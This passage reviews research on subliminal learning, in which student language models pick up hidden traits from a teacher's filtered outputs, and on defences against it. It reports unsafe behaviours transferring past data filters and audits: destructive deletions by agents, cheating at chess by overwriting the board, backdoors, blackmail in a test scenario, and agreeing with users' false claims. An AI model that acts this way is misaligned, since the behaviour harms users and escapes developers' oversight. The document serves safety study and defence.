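The researchers then added and removed these vectors to see whether they caused the transfer. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it name the animal much more often. Cancelling the student's change along that direction removed more than half of its new preference. Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote numbers with the cat prompt still in place prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to the teacher without the cat prompt was enough to produce numbers that passed on the preference.

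On this account, a vector that makes a model favour cats also affects which numbers it chooses, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes any mention of cats but not these effects. Learning the vector helps the student predict the numbers, so the student also acquires the preference, much as learning the auxiliary outputs also brought digit reading in the one-step theorem. Students even learned random steering vectors from a teacher's numbers, but these did not give them any recognisable trait.

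The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the better the teacher's vector steered the original model, the more the student's preference tended to rise (correlation 0.75). Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation (0.80) across 102 Pythia teachers that preferred dogs, but it disappeared once they accounted for the strength of each teacher's preference. Steering may therefore predict transfer partly because it reflects how strong the preference is, at least among teachers that share a favourite animal.

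Blank and colleagues found that, in Qwen, adding the vector does not reproduce the student's whole preference, and removing it does not eliminate that preference. Their results were also less clear when they trained for ten passes through the data instead of two.

Other experiments suggest a larger gap. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of steered teachers closely copied the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers barely did, though they acquired comparable preferences. The two groups measured their animal vectors differently, which may explain the poor match. That difference would not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to produce a preference when they trained a single vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, though they tried only one layer in each model.

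Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on letter counting. It reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best subliminal students. On counts from 11 to 15, which were outside the teacher's training range, those students still got 11.1% right, while the vector got none right. A single vector therefore seems to explain the transfer of simple preferences better than the transfer of skills.

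### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. The rank of a LoRA addition limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. In a test with a teacher that favored wolves, the student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect also disappeared under full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights.

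The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. The students had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. Without that prompt, the rank-32 student's wolf rate dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. In students of cat-loving and eagle-loving teachers, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen". The preference had become attached to text present in both training and testing.

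The effect can still be strong when it depends on context. When the prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the wolf rate reached 97.9% at rank 8. Fine-tuning and everyday use may well also share a default system prompt.

Researchers also disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues found transfer only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately. They argue that in plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients drown out the signal. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer with plain gradient descent, using a learning rate several hundred times higher than Adam's.

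They also got transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia, but only with plain gradient descent. Across their experiments with different optimizers, the students that acquired the preference became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats, so the probability they gave to the correct next token typically fell by a factor of 3 to 55.

A 2026 report cited by Tang and colleagues gives better evidence against the "artifact" label. It found transfer in Qwen at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. Earlier comparisons had used one learning rate for all ranks, although lower ranks need higher rates. When the rate was tuned for each rank, 10,000 lists were enough to transfer the preference at low ranks, while high ranks and full fine-tuning needed many more. Repeating the same 10,000 lists helped less than adding new ones. So the rise and fall that Nief and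 colleagues observed came from their learning rate and dataset size, not from a limit on which ranks can transfer a trait.

Training settings may also explain why replications disagree about particular models. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time after training on 30,000 lists from prompted teachers. A failed attempt with one set of training settings is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot acquire traits this way.

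## Can filtering and auditing make distillation safe?

Subliminal learning matters for safety because developers often judge training data by what they can see in it. The argument that this is not enough has four steps:

1. Developers train models on answers that other models wrote.
2. They rely on filters to remove the bad examples.
3. A student can acquire a trait even after a filter has removed every visible example of it.
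4. Clean-looking data therefore does not show that the student is clean.

The first two steps are ordinary practice. Olmo 3, for instance, learned from answers written by two other developers' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, according to a 2026 Google DeepMind study of Gemini models. The researchers call filtering the natural way to remove unwanted behaviour from such answers, but report that it often works surprisingly poorly.

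The fourth step follows from the third for any developer who checks only the data, so most of the dispute is about the third. Experiments in which student models picked up their teachers' preference for owls support the third step, but only for a harmless preference and an artificial kind of data.

### Unsafe habits in agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a harmful trait transfers between agents, which are models that act by calling tools. They fine-tuned a small Llama model, the teacher, on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. They filtered out every plan that matched one of 25 destructive word patterns or named a destructive tool, then trained a fresh copy of the Llama model on the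 rest.

The researchers gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder step. In a second test, the student's tool calls took effect in a simulated environment, and it could investigate before acting.

| Model | Destructive first choice (plan only) | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
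| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The two control students show that part of the effect in the first test was unrelated to deletion. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote very short plans that immediately committed to one action, and their students copied this style. When the students could investigate before acting, the controls stayed fairly close to the original model, but the student of the deletion-prone teacher did not.

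The size of the effect is uncertain, since the students' first choice was destructive 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of the time in three training runs. The students obeyed nearly all explicit instructions not to delete.

Dang and colleagues then used a second language model to check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. In a trial, the model had caught all five destructive examples, but it flagged only one more of the 1,200 plans for removal, and transfer did not fall.

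One possible reason is that the filter created a signal. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the plans from the deletion-prone teacher but almost none from the control teachers, so some tasks disappeared from the student's training set. If the pattern of missing tasks transmits the trait, every remaining plan can be harmless, and an auditor who reads them one at a time will find nothing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because transfer continued in larger models whose plans mostly passed the filter.

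### Cheating and new skills

Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can also pass on a tendency to cheat through number lists. They steered a Qwen model until it cheated in nearly every game against a chess engine that it could beat only by tampering with the game, such as by overwriting the board. They then trained students on 100,000 number lists from this teacher, using its probabilities as targets.

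These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone does not make a model cheat.

The same paper provides the strongest evidence that students can gain an ability they lacked. Before training, the model that later learned to predict a small random network's outputs answered in the right format only 3 times in 3,000. After training, it explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 27% for the best linear formula and 92% for the teacher, so it had learned some of the behaviour that a linear formula can't capture.

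Backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, transferred in some experiments but not in others.

Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much this matters in production. Commercial training sets are larger and more varied than theirs, and may contain text related to the trait, which could make transfer stronger. But several of their results benefited from restricting LoRA to attention layers, which is not standard practice.

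### The Gemini study

Google DeepMind's study is closer to practice because its researchers examined traits that nobody had planted. Gemini already had all three of them: distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, "date confusion" (doubting that the year is really 2026), and blackmail in a test scenario the researchers call "highly contrived".

The researchers took Gemini 3 Flash as it was before fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training set, changing only the source of the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the student trained on Olmo's original answers. With two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the student's scores also tended to follow the teacher's. The differences must therefore have come from the answers.

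The researchers then looked for the answers that caused the date confusion and the blackmail. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date, and about 5% had answers that involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, and doing the same for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect, because the student still generalises from the teacher's other answers unless replacements show it a different way to behave.

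This supports the third step of the safety argument, but subliminal learning is probably not the cause. The researchers list it as one of seven possible explanations for why filtering fails, but count their results as evidence against it because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. The student also showed less date confusion than its teacher but more blackmail, which does not look like simple copying.

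Two other explanations fit date confusion and blackmail better. The remaining answers may contain traces of the trait too faint for the filter to detect, or the student may infer from them what kind of assistant it is meant to be and adopt the rest of that character. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. For blackmail, the researchers suspect that the student picks up Gemini's readiness to role-play and therefore plays the blackmailer.

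The other explanations concern the prompts or what Gemini learned in pretraining. They fit these two traits less well, because changing only the answers removed both. They could still explain distress, which depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

### Does a trait fade over generations?

A student model can later serve as a teacher, so a trait might fade or build up along a chain of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports on three chains that began with teachers with a preference for owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained only on number lists from the generation before.

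The original teachers named owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untrained model never named an owl in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because a large share of their lists passed the filter, so these chains may not be typical. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

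A behavioural test in the wrong context can miss a trait that is still present. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never named owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on all 20 test prompts. When the researchers added the students' shift to the untrained model, it named owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

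There is less evidence that traits build up. The same paper summarises work by Roe and colleagues, who repeatedly fine-tuned models with seven different traits. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare cases where one grew, the model's writing got worse.

### Why the right audit depends on the route

Madl argues that no single audit can catch every hidden trait, because different traits reach the student by different routes. One route runs through the model's vocabulary. A language model computes the logit of each token as the product of its last hidden state h with a row of weights w for that token, so a change in h changes the logit by

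Δz = w · Δh

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state h, so the rows have to overlap, and related words usually overlap most. Suppose the row for "eight" is (1, 0) and the row for "seven" is (0.8, 0.6). Training that moves h by (1, 0) raises the logit of "eight" by 1 and that of "seven" by 0.8, even if "seven" never appears in the loss.

Madl trained teachers to favour a brand name, then left that name out of the student's loss. The student's probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average across ten brands, about 2,500 times its starting value. In a similar test with a single word, leaving out both the word and the 100 tokens with the most similar rows cut the probability from 0.49 to 0.03. Leaving out 100 other tokens of similar frequency instead made no difference.

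Filtering fails here, but the training signal is related to the trait because the teacher's scores for similar words carry the information. This makes the case closer to Hinton's missing 3s. The effect was much smaller when Madl tested the same route with number lists.

A developer can find this kind of trait after training. Madl compared each student's token probabilities with those of students known to be clean and looked for the largest unexplained rise. The favoured token was among the top five candidates in all 32 students tested. Removing the overlap between its row and those of its neighbours then eliminated the preference without measurably harming the model's other predictions. The coverage score, which works before training in the digit network, does not help here because this route does not depend on the starting weights.

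Flattery transferred in a different way. Madl taught a small Gemma model to agree with users' false claims, then distilled it with words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" left out of the loss. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and leaving out similar words too reduced this only to 59%. When Madl combined parts of the student with parts of the original model, the result showed the flattery if it had the student's inner layers, but not if it had only the student's output weights.

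None of the audits Madl tried usefully detected the flattery. The token scan showed that the student was unusual, but removing the suspicious tokens left the flattery unchanged, because no single word corresponds to it. The prompts still contained claims to agree or disagree with, so the trait did not transfer through unrelated data. Madl could easily measure the flattery by comparing how often the student agreed with false and true claims, but the audits failed at the harder task of finding a trait the auditor doesn't already suspect.

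### Using a different base model

The simplest defence is to choose a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. The developer has to know where both models came from, but does not need to know which trait might transfer.

This works well for number lists. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on lists from teachers made malicious by a prompt. The student gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time when the teacher was also Qwen, but only 0.4% when it was Llama and never when it was Gemma. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that letter counting did not transfer from Qwen to Nemotron, another model family.

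Using a teacher from a different base model works less well when the signal is in something the two models share. The single-word preferences Madl studied passed from Pythia to RedPajama, an independently trained model with the same tokenizer, as strongly as between copies of Pythia. The Gemini traits also passed between models with different starting weights. The main drawback is that a developer could no longer use one version of a model to train another from the same base.

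### Rewriting the training data

Paraphrasing needs no knowledge of the trait either, but the results conflict. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues explored it as a defence. In the paper's own tests on mathematics problems, students still acquired the teacher's favourite animal in many but not all cases. These tests paraphrased only the prompts, so any signal in the teacher's answers remained. The paper also cites Gisler and colleagues, who found that traits can transfer through faithful paraphrases and even through text whose meaning contradicts the trait.

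Having another model write new answers worked better in the Gemini study, and replacing a small share of the answers was enough. But the researchers first had to work out which prompts mattered, and the student may pick up the other model's traits instead.

### Limiting how far the student moves

If a developer knows which trait to prevent, training can penalise movement towards it. Liu and colleagues first compare how a model scores a fixed set of answers with and without a prompt that induces the trait. From this they build a single number that rises as the model moves towards the trait. If δ is the change in that number since training began, the student minimises

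L = task loss + λ · [max(0, δ − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − δ)²]

The penalty is zero while δ stays between τ_low and τ_high, and λ sets its strength outside that range. In Qwen students, the penalty cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, while accuracy on the number task fell by at most 0.14 percentage points. In Llama students, accuracy fell by about 4 points in the tests on animal preferences, most of which had barely transferred in the first place. The method protects only against traits the developer has specified, and Liu and colleagues have not shown that it withstands longer training or deliberate evasion.

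Yanagisawa and colleagues' liminal training penalises early changes in the student's outputs and requires only the original model. It had little effect on the digit network. On the mathematics problems, it reduced the average rise in preference for the teacher's favourite animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the average gain in accuracy fell only slightly, from 23.0 to 22.2 points. Llama's accuracy gain fell more, by 7.3 points.

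In another test, the teacher solved problems in French. Ordinary students then answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time. Students given liminal training did so 5.5% of the time, the same rate as the original model, but their accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary students. It is unknown whether the method works for dangerous traits, because the researchers could not reliably get misalignment to transfer in the models they used.

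### Finding a trait nobody has named

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find a trait without knowing what it is. Their method needs the base model and several different datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on each dataset and record how its weights change. They expect the trait to appear in every change to about the same degree, while skills such as coding vary with the dataset.

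The method estimates the trait's direction as

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Suppose the trait has an average strength of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while a skill has an average of 6 and a variance of 10, and the two vary independently. The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.6 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

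Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate if the trait is much more consistent across datasets than any skill and the tasks don't require it. The formula always returns a direction, so a developer still has to amplify it in the model and read the output to see whether it represents a trait. In tests on Qwen, models with the direction amplified brought up their favourite animal in unrelated conversations. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance. The method requires a separate training run for each dataset.

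So far the method has worked only on animal preferences. It would miss a trait that transfers unevenly, but Egan and colleagues argue that such a trait is less of a threat because students will not acquire it reliably. This is only partly reassuring, since a developer might happen to train on a dataset that transfers the trait strongly.

### Is visible contamination the bigger problem?

Sceptics can reply that a channel this sensitive to LoRA rank and system prompts may matter less in practice than ordinary contamination, where a careful reader could spot the bad examples. Several of these results support them. Yanagisawa and colleagues struggled to transfer misalignment at all, and Liu and colleagues' Llama students gave malicious answers less than 1% of the time even without a defence. Dang and colleagues' most realistic test used a benchmark of shell tasks and a teacher that gave files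 overly permissive access settings. The student did the same on 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, too few to distinguish from chance. The most realistic case, Gemini, probably did not involve subliminal learning.

That is a good reason for developers to deal with ordinary contamination first, but it is not a reason to trust their filters. Deleting the relevant examples did not work for Gemini either, and the researchers found the link between role-play and blackmail only after guessing that it might exist.
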